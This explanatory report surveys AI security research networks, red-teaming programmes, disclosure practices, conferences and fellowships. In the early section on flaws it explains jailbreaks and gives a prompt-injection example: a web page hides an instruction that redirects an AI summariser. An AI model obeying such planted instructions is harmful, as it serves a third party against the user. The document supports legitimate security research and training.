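# Community-run AI security research networks: how they share work, mentor members and gain early access to company models and research

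## What are these networks, and who runs them?

AI security research networks are groups of people who look for flaws in AI systems and share their findings with one another, the developers or the public. Most members are outside researchers, who do not work for the company whose system they test. Some meet on chat servers and at hacker conferences, some compete for prizes, and some are on a list of specialists whom a developer such as OpenAI or Microsoft contacts when it has a model to test.

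Practitioners call this work red teaming, which means attacking a system with its owner's permission to find its flaws. Large developers also employ their own red teams. The Berkman Klein Center's *An Inside look at Microsoft's AI Red Team* describes Microsoft's team as a group of technical experts who imitate real attacks. It quotes Ram Shankar Siva Kumar, who has served on the team, comparing the work to a game of cat and mouse.

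In a community-run network, members or volunteers decide who joins and what the group shares. In a company-run network, an AI developer picks a standing pool of outside researchers and calls on them. The word "community" doesn't reliably show who runs a network, because companies use it too. OpenAI (2023) called its Red Teaming Network "a community of trusted and experienced experts" when it opened applications, although the company selects the members. Gray Swan, a security company, calls its competition platform "community-driven".

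### What counts as a flaw

A security flaw in ordinary software is usually a mistake in the code, such as failing to check an input or giving the wrong users access to a file. AI systems have these flaws too, because a chatbot consists of a model inside a lot of ordinary software. They also have flaws that aren't in any particular line of code, because a model learns its behaviour from data and a person can sometimes use prompts to make it behave differently.

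A jailbreak is an input that makes a model produce what its developer trained it to refuse. *RedTeam Arena* (2024) gives a harmless example. In it, LMSYS, a research group that compares language models, announces a public game it built with a hacker community known as BASI. In the game's first round, Bad Words, the player tries to coax a model into saying a rude word.

The developer and blogger Simon Willison, in *163 posts tagged “prompt-injection”*, defines prompt injection as an attack on applications built on top of language models. It works through material that the system reads. For example, someone might ask an assistant to summarise a web page with a soup recipe, where the page's owner has hidden a line telling any AI reader to finish with a poem about pineapples. If the summary ends with the poem, the injection worked. The person typing is the victim of the attack, whereas in a jailbreak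 they are the attacker. If the assistant can also send email or spend money, a hidden instruction could lead it to do something more harmful.

### Why a company's own team is not enough

Microsoft's *Enhancing AI security through global AI red teaming*, which announces the company's External Red Team Alliance (EXTRA), acknowledges that many of the highest-risk failures require specialist, linguistic or regional knowledge that no single internal team can fully reproduce. An engineer who can't read Tamil, for example, will not notice that a polite-looking answer in that language is an incitement. OpenAI's call for applicants listed 26 fields, including chemistry, child safety, law and steganography (hiding messages inside other messages). Applicants did not need experience with AI, and fluency in more than one language counted in their favour.

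AI Village, a volunteer community of hackers and data scientists, says in *Generative Red Team 3* that developers cannot account for every possible exploit because there are too many, and because people invent some attacks, such as images that carry prompt injections, only after a model's release.

The two arguments support different remedies. If a company lacks expertise, it can hire a chemist or a Tamil speaker on contract and keep their findings private. If the problem is the number of possible attacks, including those nobody has thought of yet, a list of contractors is not enough, and the company needs a large, changing group of people who keep testing after release. Neither argument shows that outsiders must be free to publish. That requires a further premise, such as that a developer may suppress bad findings if no one else knows about them, or that its competitors have the same flaw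 and need to know.

### What AI security took from software security

People in software security had this quarrel a generation earlier. In the 1990s, people who found flaws began to post them on public mailing lists, many because vendors had ignored their private reports. Bugtraq, founded in 1993, became the best known of these lists. The posts quickly alerted both system administrators and attackers to dangers. DEF CON, the annual hacker conference in Las Vegas, also began in 1993 and gave these people a place to meet and present their work. It later added "villages", each with its own speciality. One of them, AI Village, organised the first Generative Red Team in 2023, an event at which members of the public tested language models.

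The compromise was coordinated disclosure, in which the finder reports a flaw privately, gives those affected time to fix it, and then publishes. If several companies share the flaw, they may all receive the finding under an embargo, an agreed period of secrecy. Bug bounties added payment for each valid report of a flaw in the products a company has opened to testing. The company often also offers a safe harbour, a promise not to sue or ban researchers who test in good faith and within its rules. AI researchers have borrowed from all of these practices. LMSYS planned to make the data from its game public after a short disclosure delay, and AI Village points to bug bounties, which anyone can join, as the way traditional security finds what developers missed.

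Disclosure rules borrowed from software security fit AI imperfectly because they assume that a fix will follow the waiting period. In *From Firewalls to Frontiers*, Sinha, Grimes and colleagues (2025) observe that many of the best-known AI flaws have no known fix. A small code change often fixes a software bug, but researchers have made little progress in over a decade of studying images that fool image classifiers. The paper's authors respond that software also has flaws that cannot be fixed, such as Spectre, a class of weaknesses in modern processors, and that the industry copes by blocking known exploits and making attacks harder. They would keep the existing disclosure system for AI and allow longer timelines where necessary.

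Their opponents want separate disclosure centres and bounties for AI because they think the old rules would impose the wrong structure on a rapidly changing field. Sinha and colleagues reply that attackers take the easiest path into a system, whether it runs through the model or the software around it. This argument seems right about how to test, but it helps less in deciding when to publish, because an embargo on a flaw that nobody can fix either never ends or ends with the flaw still open.

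### What "early access" can mean

Early access means receiving something, such as a model, before the public does. OpenAI tells members of its network that it may contact them to test a new model. Some developers also run trusted access programmes, which give vetted users a model with fewer security restrictions than the public version. "Early" describes this second kind of access only loosely, because the public may never get the less restricted model.

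Early access may also mean seeing a finding before it is published. A vendor that receives a private report has this kind of access, and so do researchers who show one another their work before publication. Competition rules also give organisers early access. For some weeks, Gray Swan has findings that the public does not, because by default it forbids entrants to discuss or share jailbreaks until it has awarded all the prizes in a challenge. Every entrant also grants the company and its partners an irrevocable licence to use the submission.

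Early access may also be to a tool. Willison had a few days with Google's Gemini command-line program, which lets developers work with the model from a terminal, before Google released it in June 2025. Google released the source code too, so anyone could then inspect the program.

A community that builds no models can offer its members early access to an unreleased model only if the model's developer agrees. It can also offer them early findings, because these usually come from researchers, who then pass them to the developer. It can perhaps offer tools that members wrote themselves.

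### Seven networks compared

The networks differ in who admits members, who pays, who sets the scope of a test (which systems and which kinds of failure), and who decides on publication. Testers do not always settle these terms beforehand. In a review that Sinha and colleagues cite, none of 99 papers on AI red teaming reported a pre-engagement stage, when a conventional red team agrees on rules with the system's owner.

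Three of the seven networks below grew out of hacker culture. AI Village's *Community* advertises no membership form. Newcomers post an introduction on the group's chat server, and an existing member then unlocks the rest of it, according to AI Village's *Discord Community*. BT6 is a collective led by the pseudonymous hacker Pliny the Liberator. It vets candidates on skill and integrity, and had 28 members in two cohorts at the time of *Jailbreaking AGI*, Latent Space's podcast interview with Pliny and his colleague John V. Prompt||GTFO is a series of sessions where security practitioners show each other attacks and defences. Goldberg's *Prompt||GTFO Season 1 AI Security Conversations* reports five sessions in the first season.

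Companies run the other four. Gray Swan Arena hosts prize competitions in breaking AI models. HackerOne, founded in 2012, manages bug bounties for organisations across the software industry. The remaining two are OpenAI's network and Microsoft's EXTRA, which combines gifts to university laboratories with a pool of specialists who take part in the company's own tests.

| Network | Who admits members? | Who pays? | Who sets the scope of a test? | Who decides on publication? |
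|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Village | Existing members, after an introduction | Sponsors | AI Village and its partners, for Generative Red Team events | The researcher; AI Village offers a blog and events |
| BT6 | BT6, after vetting | Presumably the clients | Presumably client and BT6 together | Disputed ground: BT6 wants open data, clients may not |
| Prompt\|\|GTFO | Unclear; volunteers organise it | Unclear | Nobody; speakers bring their own work | Apparently each speaker |
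| Gray Swan Arena | Gray Swan; adults may register, except from five countries | Gray Swan and supporters of a challenge | Gray Swan, challenge by challenge | Gray Swan, at least until it has awarded the prizes |
| HackerOne | HackerOne for an account; clients for private programmes | Clients | Clients | Usually the client, by giving or refusing consent |
| OpenAI Red Teaming Network | OpenAI | OpenAI, per project | OpenAI | OpenAI, under a non-disclosure agreement |
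| Microsoft EXTRA | Microsoft | Microsoft, by gifts to 18 laboratories; specialists' pay unclear | The laboratories for their research; presumably Microsoft for specialists' tests | Presumably the laboratories for their research; unclear for specialists |

A researcher who wants to publish would learn little from how easy a network is to join. Gray Swan accepts almost any adult, but it writes the challenges and controls when entrants may talk. BT6 is hard to join, but its leaders say it won't take work if it can't make the data public.

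Communities control their own membership but not access to unreleased models. AI Village can admit anyone to its chat server, but joining does not give a member access to a model that OpenAI has not yet released. People OpenAI selects may get that access, along with a non-disclosure agreement (NDA), a contract that forbids them to reveal what they saw or found. OpenAI says that membership in its network does not by itself stop people from publishing their other research, and that it has often published findings from the testing.

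Funders usually also set the scope. The gifts in EXTRA are the clearest exception. Microsoft chose the 18 laboratories, but it attaches no deliverables to the gifts and says it does not want to steer the research towards its products.

Developers have less control than this may suggest, because it covers only what they have not released. Once a model is public, anyone with an account can look for flaws in it, though the developer's terms of use may forbid some tests. BT6's own page, *Frontier AI Red Team*, claims that Pliny has broken every frontier model within hours of release. The page is promotional and does not prove that this holds for every model. But the claim concerns models already on the market, so an outsider can build a reputation as a tester without early access. Without that access, however, the outsider cannot warn the developer of flaws before the public has the model.

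BT6 fits neither definition well. Its members choose one another, as in a community, but it also takes work from AI laboratories, companies and governments, as a consultancy does. According to the Latent Space interview, BT6 turns down work unless the data is open, yet its page promises prospective clients "total discretion". These policies are compatible if the discretion covers a client's name and not the results, but BT6 does not say whether it does.

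Gray Swan and HackerOne are intermediaries, not self-governing communities or AI developers picking their own testers. Governments can also take part in such platforms. For a challenge with a $170,000 prize pool, Gray Swan (2025) named the British and American state AI institutes as judges and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind among the supporters.

Prompt||GTFO seems to be the clearest example of volunteers talking to volunteers. Goldberg praises it for having no vendors, in a post on the blog of Knostic, a company that sells AI security. According to [un]prompted's *Call for Speakers* (2026), volunteers behind Prompt||GTFO and several other events created the [un]prompted conference. Its chair is Gadi Evron, who founded and runs Knostic, according to the speaker's note to his *We Live in the Future* (2026). This doesn't mean that Knostic decides who speaks, but "community-run" is a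 matter of degree in a field where the people who organise volunteer events may also have products to sell.

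## How do the communities admit members and share work?

AI Village admits almost everyone and gives more powers to people who contribute. BT6 chooses a few dozen members, and one of its leaders co-founded a very large chat server that anyone can join. The volunteers who run Prompt||GTFO and the [un]prompted conferences are much more selective about speakers than about the audience.

### Open entry at AI Village

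Sven Cattell founded AI Village in 2018 as one of DEF CON's villages, where volunteers run talks, contests and workshops. Between conferences, its members meet on Discord, a chat service that lets groups organize discussions into channels by topic.

After a newcomer to AI Village introduces themselves, a member gives them the Villager role, which opens most of the channels. Newcomers don't have to pass a test or find someone to vouch for them. There are three higher roles. ElderVillagers have given talks or workshops, or have taken part for a long time, and they can invite people and make them Villagers. Officers have organised substantial events or content, and they can moderate discussions and help start new projects. Board members have full moderation powers and deal with complaints about harassment.

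People earn these roles by working for the community, not by being good at finding flaws. A member can rise by running a good workshop for beginners, but one who only finds a serious flaw and reports it privately to the developer stays a Villager. This suits a group that wants to educate people, but a developer looking for skilled testers would learn little from a list of Officers. AI Village's guide to the server doesn't explain who decides whether a contribution is large enough or how people join the Board, and it mentions no elections or fixed terms. Anyone can join the community, but promotion to the highest roles may depend on whom a member knows.

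Members share work in channels for research, tools and code, and capture-the-flag contests, in which players solve security puzzles for points. They also hold two weekly journal clubs on academic papers, one of them about privacy and ethics. AI Village invites anyone to write for its blog, propose a talk or demonstration, or contribute workshop material. Anyone who introduces themselves can join the server, so a member who has found an unfixed flaw has good reason not to post it there.

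The engineer Anshumaan Mishra, for example, shared his work in person with a poster at DEF CON in August 2026. *Logging the AI*, an admiring profile in Republic World, describes how he spent a day in AI Village's area explaining a small program to whoever walked past. The program records what people ask a locally run AI model and which tools the model tries to use, then passes the records to software that many security teams already have. Mishra had built it outside his job and released it in May, so visitors got no early access to it, but they could question him about it. Some asked how the detection worked, and others only wanted to know if it would fit their existing systems. Mishra said these conversations taught him to describe the idea in terms of what each listener cared about.

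AI Village looks for sponsors to keep its programmes free. Visitors in August still have to buy a DEF CON badge, but its server is free to join, and a student in a country without a security industry can join the same discussions as an engineer at Google.

### BT6 and the BASI server

BT6 says on its own page that it has 27 active "operators", its term for members. Its leaders gave the number as 28 in their interview with Latent Space, so one may have left or be inactive. BT6 also claims more than 160 years of combined experience, more than 4,000 reported vulnerabilities and more than 30 conference talks.

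These are the group's own figures. They average about six years of experience and 150 reports per operator, which is believable for people who have spent years on bug bounties, as BT6 says some of its members have. But BT6 does not say how many of the reports concern AI models rather than ordinary websites, or how many the recipients accepted as valid, so a prospective client can learn little from the total about how well the group tests AI.

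BT6 also doesn't publish its tests of skill and integrity. Skill is easier to judge than integrity, because a candidate can point to jailbreaks they have published or bounties they have won. Integrity is especially hard to judge when people hide their names. Pliny the Liberator and John V both use pseudonyms, and Latent Space altered their voices for the interview. A client can't run an ordinary background check on a pseudonym, so BT6 presumably relies on what its members have seen a candidate do over time. This can be good evidence, because someone who has spent years building a reputation under one pseudonym would lose it by leaking a client's secrets. But the same person may have a worse record under another name that nobody in the group knows about.

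The BASI server, which Latent Space spells "Bossy", is much larger and doesn't select its members in this way. John V co-founded it, and people can find it by searching or by asking either man on the social network X. Latent Space puts its membership at 40,000. This figure also comes from the group itself, and Discord membership counts include people who joined once and never came back.

If the figure is right, BASI has about 1,400 members for every BT6 operator. BT6 does not say how many of its operators came from the BASI server, but the two would work well together. The server gives thousands of people a place to learn from one another and show their skills, and BT6 can then choose a few whose work its members have already seen. The benefits are unequal, because a BASI member may teach others a useful technique without ever taking part in BT6's engagements with AI laboratories.

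### Prompt||GTFO and [un]prompted

The name Prompt||GTFO adapts a hacker slogan meaning "show a working proof or get out." In his account of the first season, Goldberg names twelve speakers, several of whom had built something useful instead of breaking something. Justin Borland, for example, had a language model write a parser, a small program that extracts data from text. The parser did the job 500 times faster than the model had. Dean Valentine showed a way to log requests to a model so that developers can trace errors, and neither he nor Borland needed to write a paper before presenting their work to colleagues.

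[un]prompted gives this kind of talk a much bigger audience. The first conference took place in San Francisco on 3 and 4 March 2026. An attendee, wkandek (2026), reports that more than 700 people came in person, more than 1,500 followed online, and others couldn't get places. The second was due to run from 27 to 29 October. Bruce Schneier (2026), a well-known writer on security, spoke there and, in *AI Security*, praised three days of "very dense talks". He divides the field into security of AI, security with AI and security from AI, and found good talks on all three.

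The organisers charge practitioners $175 and offer free tickets to people who need help with the cost, according to [un]prompted's *The AI Security Practitioner Conference*. A separate site, [un]prompted.au, advertises an Australian conference with the same name, which had 24 sessions in 2026 and will return in 2027. The site does not specify whether its organisers are connected with those in San Francisco.

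### How the organisers choose talks

[un]prompted's *Call for Speakers* (2026) describes how talks were chosen for October. Applicants had to send an abstract of up to 200 words, an outline with timings, and evidence, such as code, attack results or data from a system in use. In the first round, reviewers scored the proposals without knowing who had written them. Technical depth and quality of evidence each made up 40% of the score, and relevance to practitioners and novelty 10% each. In the second round, reviewers also considered the speakers and their earlier talks, but used a speaker's record only to break ties.

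These weights favour strong evidence over novelty. Suppose one applicant has a new attack tested only on a toy system, and another has measured a familiar defence in a real company. Reviewers give both 7 out of 10 for depth and for relevance. The first applicant gets 10 for novelty but 4 for evidence, for a weighted total of 6.1. The second gets 2 for novelty and 9 for evidence, and ranks higher with 7.3.

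Blind scoring should help people who aren't well known, but it helps less when the evidence in a proposal reveals who wrote it. For instance, two Salesforce speakers at the March conference described a system that monitors about 1.8 million prompts a day from AI agents at 55,000 organisations, according to an unofficial agenda, *[un]prompted Conference*. Few companies could have written that proposal, so a reviewer might easily guess which one did. An independent researcher also has no way to collect evidence on this scale.

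The organisers ban product pitches but allow speakers who work for security vendors. The March speakers included staff of Palo Alto Networks, Wiz, Zenity and XBOW. A talk based on honest data can still advertise the speaker's employer, but the organisers require speakers to bring evidence, which gives listeners something to check.

AI developers also sent speakers: Heather Adkins and John "Four" Flynn from Google, Paul McMillan and Ryan Lopopolo from OpenAI, Nicholas Carlini from Anthropic, Natalie Isak and Waris Gill from Microsoft, and Joshua Saxe from Meta. Most talked about using AI to find flaws, write safer code or detect attacks. wkandek noticed that the speakers from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI seemed to have no limit on tokens, the units of text by which developers charge for their models. Outside researchers have to pay for tokens, so a method that works well inside Anthropic may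 be too expensive for most of the audience to try.

### Did attendees see anything before the public?

At the March event, Johann Rehberger, who directs a red team, presented previously undisclosed ways to attack products including Google's Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot, according to the unofficial agenda. The agenda does not record whether the companies had already fixed these flaws. Aaron Brown of Amazon's cloud division used the event to release a free environment for training security agents, according to *[un]prompted 2026*, a collection of unsigned summaries. IBM's podcast *Security Intelligence* counts the Zero Day Clock among the biggest announcements. The coalition of experts behind it argues that attackers now exploit new flaws so quickly that the industry has to rethink how it manages them.

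Adkins and Flynn discussed CodeMender, Google's project for automatically finding and fixing flaws in code. Clint Gibler, who had a small role on the programme committee, wrote in tl;dr sec's *Unprompted Talk Summaries, AI Bot Hacking GitHub Actions, AI Skills* that they went into a bit more detail than Google's original blog post. He was struck by how rigorously Google checks each proposed fix. A company's researchers perhaps most often give attendees a fuller account of something the company has already announced.

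Other speakers presented work that was already public. The security company AISLE talked about 12 flaws that its AI system had found in OpenSSL, software that encrypts much of the internet's traffic. OpenSSL's maintainers had released fixes for them in January. Microsoft's speakers described a method, published in a September 2025 paper, for organisations to share information about prompt injections with each other. Nothing on the agenda suggests that a developer let the audience try an unreleased model.

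Attendees got even the new material only hours or days before the public. People were watching online, Gibler published photographs of slides that same week, and [un]prompted later released every session as a podcast.

Speakers in October had to submit their presentations to the programme committee four weeks in advance and rehearse before committee members. If a talk includes an unfixed flaw, the committee learns of it about a month before the audience. The call for speakers contains no rule on how committee members should treat such a finding, and no question about whether applicants have reported it to the developer. The organisers may deal with this privately, but a published rule would help applicants who have promised a developer to keep a flaw secret until a certain date.

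### Do conferences help people find colleagues?

Gadi Evron, who chairs [un]prompted, opened the March conference with a talk called "Research conferences aren't effective". Thinkst's *Opening Words* (2026), an entry in a catalogue of security talks, credits the original version to Joe Stewart, who gave it years earlier at another event. The complaint is that attendees, many of them shy, arrive without knowing who could help them or whom they could help, talk to three to twelve people at random, and go home. According to the unofficial agenda, Evron's remedy was to match people deliberately.

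A rough calculation supports him. Suppose 700 people attend and five of them could help you with your problem. If you talk to twelve people at random, you have about an 8% chance of meeting at least one of the five. If you talk to three, the chance falls to about 2%.

People at conferences go to talks on subjects they care about and ask the speaker a question afterwards, which makes them much more likely to meet someone they could work with. Being well known helps further. Gibler enjoyed meeting several people whose work he had long admired, and others came up to thank him for his newsletter. Newcomers whom nobody recognises have a harder time, so matching would probably help them most. Evron's argument makes sense, but the abstract has no data on how many working relationships conferences produce, with or without matching.

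Louis Nyffenegger, founder of the security training company PentesterLab, argued in July 2026 that AI now changes too quickly for the usual timetable of conference talks (PentesterLab, 2026). A researcher submits a proposal four months before a conference, and by the time they speak, a developer may have turned their whole system into a single command in one of its products. Nyffenegger adds that security people rarely share how they work with AI. He says some want to protect an advantage, and many are embarrassed that their method is just a few scripts and a folder of prompts.

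He recommends a format he saw at DevOps Wollongong, an Australian event. The morning had ordinary talks. Before lunch, anyone could take the stage and propose a subject in one minute, and the audience voted. The nine most popular subjects became afternoon discussions, with three sessions in each of three rooms. The person who proposed a subject led the discussion and did not have to give a talk. People could therefore compare what had worked for them the week before and discuss things that were unfinished or had failed.

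By Nyffenegger's standard, [un]prompted moved in the wrong direction between its two conferences. The first call, [un]prompted's *Call for Speakers* (2025), closed on 29 January, less than five weeks before the conference began on 3 March. The second opened in April, 28 weeks before the October conference, and closed in September, about seven weeks before it. The organisers also told applicants that early proposals had a better chance, which rewards people for submitting work that will be old when they present it. The extra time does allow rehearsals, which probably improve the talks.

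In discussions, nobody checks the claims in advance, confident people tend to dominate, and people who weren't there usually have no recording to consult. [un]prompted publishes recordings and slides of its talks, but it tells speakers to settle any objections from their employers before they apply. An engineer whose legal department would refuse a public talk might still describe a failed project to twenty people in a room. A conference could offer both talks and discussions, as the one in Wollongong did.

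### Open and vetted admission compared

Volunteer software projects had to choose between open and vetted admission long before AI security groups did. The anthropologist Gabriella Coleman studied one such project, the free operating system Debian, in *Coding Freedom* (2013). Debian grew so quickly in the 1990s that it stopped admitting new developers for a time. When it started again, applicants had to prove their identity to an existing developer, answer questions about the project's principles and procedures, and show technical skill. This protected the software and taught newcomers what the group valued, but some applicants waited many months.

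Debian had a strong reason to be careful about admitting developers, because they can upload software that runs on other people's computers. A Villager on AI Village's server can do little more than post messages, so a brief introduction is a reasonable check. AI Village applies stricter checks later, when a member wants the power to moderate others. BT6's operators work on paying clients' systems, where one dishonest person could do serious damage. Its vetting fits that risk, though outsiders can't judge how well it works.

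Open admission brings in people whom nobody would have thought to invite, while a vetted group is more likely to choose people who resemble its existing members and share their blind spots. *Red Teaming* shows OWASP, a non-profit foundation that publishes widely used lists of software flaws, using open admission to write a technical standard. The foundation asked anyone with relevant expertise to join a chat channel and a call every two weeks, starting in September 2024, to help write guidelines for testing AI systems.

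Vetted groups are better for sharing sensitive findings. BT6's operators can discuss an unfixed flaw the day one of them finds it, if they trust one another, while AI Village's members would have to wait for a fix or tell only a few friends. For findings that are safe to publish, AI Village's open server is at least as fast and reaches many more people, since members can post a tool or a paper without asking anyone.

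Openness also makes it harder to keep quality high. Gibler's newsletter quotes the maintainers of log4j, a widely used piece of software, who had received a flood of AI-generated reports through their bug bounty. They estimated that perhaps one report in twenty described even a minor real problem. Bad submissions are a bigger burden for a conference than for a chat server, because a committee has to read every proposal while chat readers can ignore bad posts. This may be why [un]prompted demands evidence and rejects AI-generated text that the applicant has not thoroughly reviewed. BT6 avoids most of this work by admitting few people, but a small group of friends may judge one another's findings too leniently.

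Harassment is a risk in both kinds of group. On an open server, a banned member can come back under a new name. AI Village's guide tells members to report problems to Officers or the Board and promises zero tolerance, and [un]prompted requires everyone, including speakers, to accept its code of conduct. A vetted group can keep strangers out, but a member who complains may be accusing a friend of the people who decide who stays and who gets paid work. BT6's page has no complaints procedure, and AI Village's guide names nobody outside the community who could take a complaint about the Board.

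Both kinds of group also rely on a few people who do most of the work. OWASP's invitation listed two team leaders as contacts. BT6 owes much of its reputation to Pliny. Gibler credits Evron with assembling the [un]prompted committee, and Aaron Zollman and many others with "countless hours" of preparation. AI Village can replace people who leave more easily than BT6 can, because it has a ladder of roles and lets ElderVillagers admit newcomers. But moderating a server and helping speakers rehearse take evenings that volunteers could spend on their own research, and this work grows with membership.

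## How do newcomers find mentors and training?

Anyone can join AI Village's server in a few minutes, but a beginner needs more than that to become a tester a developer would hire. Newcomers who work alone usually lack feedback, computing credits, published work, and someone to vouch for them.

Beginners may not notice that they lack feedback. Someone who gets a chatbot to misbehave may not know whether the result is new, whether it would work again, or whether the developer would consider it a flaw. Someone on a corporate red team can ask a colleague, but an independent researcher may spend weeks on a flaw that somebody else has already reported. Searching published papers won't always prevent this, because the earlier report may still be private.

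Testing a public chatbot by hand is cheap, but running thousands of automated tests or training a model is expensive. Some programmes give researchers computing budgets that few people could pay for themselves. Anthropic, the developer of Claude, gives its research fellows about $15,000 a month for computing, and MATS, an independent programme that pairs researchers with mentors, gives $8,000.

Published work and references depend on earlier opportunities. MATS's *Alfie Lamerton & Joe Kwon*, which describes what two mentors look for, calls having published more than one machine learning paper a "hard-to-fake signal" that an applicant can do research. The mentors also value blog posts about experiments, which anyone can write. References are harder to get alone, and even a skilled self-taught hacker might have nobody to ask. In *2026 Winter AI Safety Fellowship Application Experiences Results*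 (2025), an applicant writes that he had two references, one from a manager at an insurance company where he had researched red teaming as an intern, and one from a professor he had worked with on a conference paper in his first year at university.

### Reading groups and practice challenges

Reading groups require the least commitment. AI Village runs weekly journal clubs, and its server has a channel where people form teams for capture-the-flag contests and post their solutions afterwards. A beginner who failed to solve a puzzle can compare their attempt with one that worked. The server also has a job board, and its guidelines say members should help newcomers find their way around.

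Newcomers can get feedback on their own work at a work-in-progress meeting, unlike at a discussion of someone else's paper. One group on Meetup, a site for organising local events, plans monthly AI security sessions where people can show unfinished research. The group's only listed member is its organiser, and it has no upcoming events. Many groups start this way, but it's difficult for anyone hoping to escape isolation, because the meetings are useful only if several people keep coming.

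Written material can reach people who have no group nearby. For *AI Security Priorities* (2026), Gekker, Steratore and colleagues asked more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and civil society to rank ways of improving AI security. An open collection of trusted tools, guidance and teaching material ranked first for cost-effectiveness but wasn't among the ten most important priorities. Some of the paper's authors work for Irregular, which sells AI security testing, though a free library would do little for the company's sales. The two rankings are compatible, since a library is cheap and helps many people a little but can't provide feedback on a beginner's draft.

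Practice challenges show newcomers whether an attempt worked. Gray Swan releases new exercises in its Proving Ground every Wednesday, and players can show employers a profile that lists their successful attempts. In October 2026, the company announced a redesigned Arena and a $300,000 challenge to find new red teamers, according to its *Latest News*.

Competition organisers can help players work out what to target, which they can't learn from a score. In *How I Won DEF CON's Generative AI Red Teaming Challenge*, published by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, the winner describes realising that the real target was the model card, the developer's account of what the model can do and how it was evaluated. The organisers helped the winner see that the evaluations in the card were broad, which suggested looking for a harmful use that the evaluations had missed. Someone practising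 alone might have kept attacking the model without questioning its documentation.

### Hackathons and short courses

Apart Research, an organisation that trains AI safety researchers, uses weekend hackathons to find people to support for longer. Teams have about 48 hours to produce a piece of research, and each team receives $400 of free computing. Apart then invites some teams to its Studio for four to six weeks, and some of those to a fellowship of four to six months.

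In Apart Lab Studio, a team spends about two weeks turning its hackathon entry into something it can share, such as a blog post, then develops a research proposal. The team has a deadline and a reader, but no tutor tells it what to do next. Apart Research's *Understanding Apart Lab Studio* tells participants that they must take the initiative in directing their projects.

By November 2025, Apart had attracted more than 5,000 participants to 45 hackathons and received 485 research reports. It had supported 45 people in the Studio since December 2024 and 105 fellows since it began. It counted 22 peer-reviewed publications by fellows and 30 placements at other organisations. Even if all 30 placements went to fellows, fewer than a third of the fellows had one. The true share may be higher, because Apart says it kept limited data on participants at local sites.

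These figures come from a fundraising post in which Apart also explains why it helps so few people for long. A hackathon for 300 people costs about $12,500, or $42 per person, while supporting one person costs about $1,000 in the Studio and $5,000 in the fellowship. Apart says that ending support for most people after a hackathon is "a feature", because it can then spend more on the strongest participants. Most participants therefore get a weekend's experience and perhaps a report they can show.

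Some hackathons also offer introductions to employers. Apart advertised one on Meetup for January 2026 that offered a fast track to job interviews at Lucid Computing and to two fellowships. For someone without references, an interview could be more useful than a share of the $2,000 prize pool.

Short courses offer more teaching. The AI Security Bootcamp (AISB) planned a week of lectures and practical exercises in Singapore in April 2026 for 10 to 12 people. Its organisers paid for the course and accommodation but generally not for travel. Applicants needed at least five years of security experience and had to pass a written application, a short work exercise and a 30-minute interview. The bootcamp supplied preparatory lessons on AI, so it suited security professionals who were new to AI.

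SPAR runs a three-month remote programme that takes 5 to 20 hours a week, which suits people who need to keep a job or finish a degree. According to SPAR's *Research program for AI risks*, mentees get guidance and research experience, and mentors get help with their own projects. That help gives busy professionals a reason to mentor someone they don't know, though a mentor who mainly wants help may give the mentee tedious work.

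### The AI Security Fellowship

The AI Security Fellowship runs for four months and involves a similar weekly commitment. The Heron AI Security Initiative organises it with Apart Research, whose name appears on the application form. TechCongress, an unrelated organisation, runs a programme of the same name that places experienced technologists in American federal agencies (TechCongress, *AI Security Fellowship*).

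Heron's fellows work remotely in small teams on projects guided by an expert adviser. The listing *Heron AI Security Fellowship* says they can work 8 to 30 hours a week and use shared offices in London, Tel Aviv and San Francisco. A second listing, *AI Security Fellowship*, adds that fellows get computing resources, access to AI models and a chance to co-author papers. An AI system wrote both listings, so candidates should check the details with Heron.

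On the application form for Apart Research's *Heron AI Security Fellowship*, applicants rank three projects from a list that the organisers have already approved. They can include a work sample, and they give the hours they expect to be free so that the organisers can team up people with overlapping schedules. The project listings require no experience in AI, but they rule out most beginners by requiring strong experience in security or cryptography.

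Fellows receive $1,000 to $2,000 for each stage they complete. The listings don't give the number of stages, but if there were four, a fellow would earn $4,000 to $8,000 in total. That is $29 to $58 an hour for someone working 8 hours a week, or $8 to $15 for someone working 30. The stipend makes more sense as a supplement to a salary than as a replacement for one.

Heron and Apart don't appear to have published how many people applied, how many became fellows or what the fellows produced. According to the listings, fellows will produce papers, prototypes or technical reports, but published papers would be stronger evidence than that promise. An applicant could reasonably ask Heron how many people finished the last round and request the names of two who would talk about it.

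### How it compares with Anthropic's fellowship and MATS

Anthropic's programme for security fellows is a full-time commitment, and MATS requires fellows to spend about ten weeks in Berkeley or London.

| | AI Security Fellowship | Anthropic's security fellows | MATS, autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duration | Four months, part-time | Four months, full-time | About ten weeks |
| Location | Remote | US, UK or Canada | Berkeley or London |
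| Pay | $1,000–$2,000 per stage | $3,850 a week in the US | $5,000 a month, plus housing and meals |
| Computing | Provided; amount unclear | About $15,000 a month | $8,000 a month |
| Who proposes projects? | Organisers and advisers | Anthropic's mentors | Mentors |

Mentors shape the research in all three programmes. At Anthropic, they pitch ideas that fit the company's priorities, and fellows choose one and develop it with them. MATS is independent of AI developers, but some of its mentors work for them. MATS's *Krishnamurthy Dvijotham (Dj)* describes projects supervised by a Google DeepMind scientist who leads work on secure AI agents. In either programme, a fellow who wants to study a subject that no developer cares about may therefore have to look for a mentor outside those companies.

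None of the three makes clear in its public descriptions who owns the code, data or findings. Anthropic's stated goal is a public output, such as a paper, but the right to publish work is different from owning it. The mentor's employer might want to use the code, or ask for a delay if the paper reveals an unfixed flaw. Fellows should therefore get written answers before they start. Anthropic does benefit from some of the work. One fellow developed a way to respond quickly to new jailbreaks, which Anthropic says became a key part of its safeguards.

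Anthropic has the best data on what happens to its fellows. More than 200 have taken part since early 2025. Over 65% have published work from the fellowship, and over 35% of those in past cohorts later joined the company full-time. In its advertisement for security fellows, Anthropic says 25–50% of fellows in previous cohorts received a full-time offer and over 80% in one earlier cohort produced papers. The overall publication rate is lower, perhaps partly because some recent fellows' papers haven't appeared yet.

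MATS is also large. According to MATS (2025), its summer 2025 cohort had 98 scholars and 57 mentors, and every scholar contributed to a poster session. In *9 weeks of mentored AI safety research in London*, Pivotal, another independent fellowship, lists Google DeepMind and the UK's AI Security Institute among its alumni's employers. The list shows that such careers are possible, but an applicant would also need to know how many alumni found no job in the field.

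### From competitions to paid work

Sami Jawhar took part in an Apart hackathon and then joined the technical staff of METR, an organisation that measures what AI models can do. METR's work overlaps with red teaming, but it often measures how well a model performs a task and does not only look for flaws. Apart says that Jawhar got the job largely because of his hackathon project. METR had also used Apart to obtain hundreds of test tasks and find people to hire, so the hackathon gave entrants a way to show their work to an employer.

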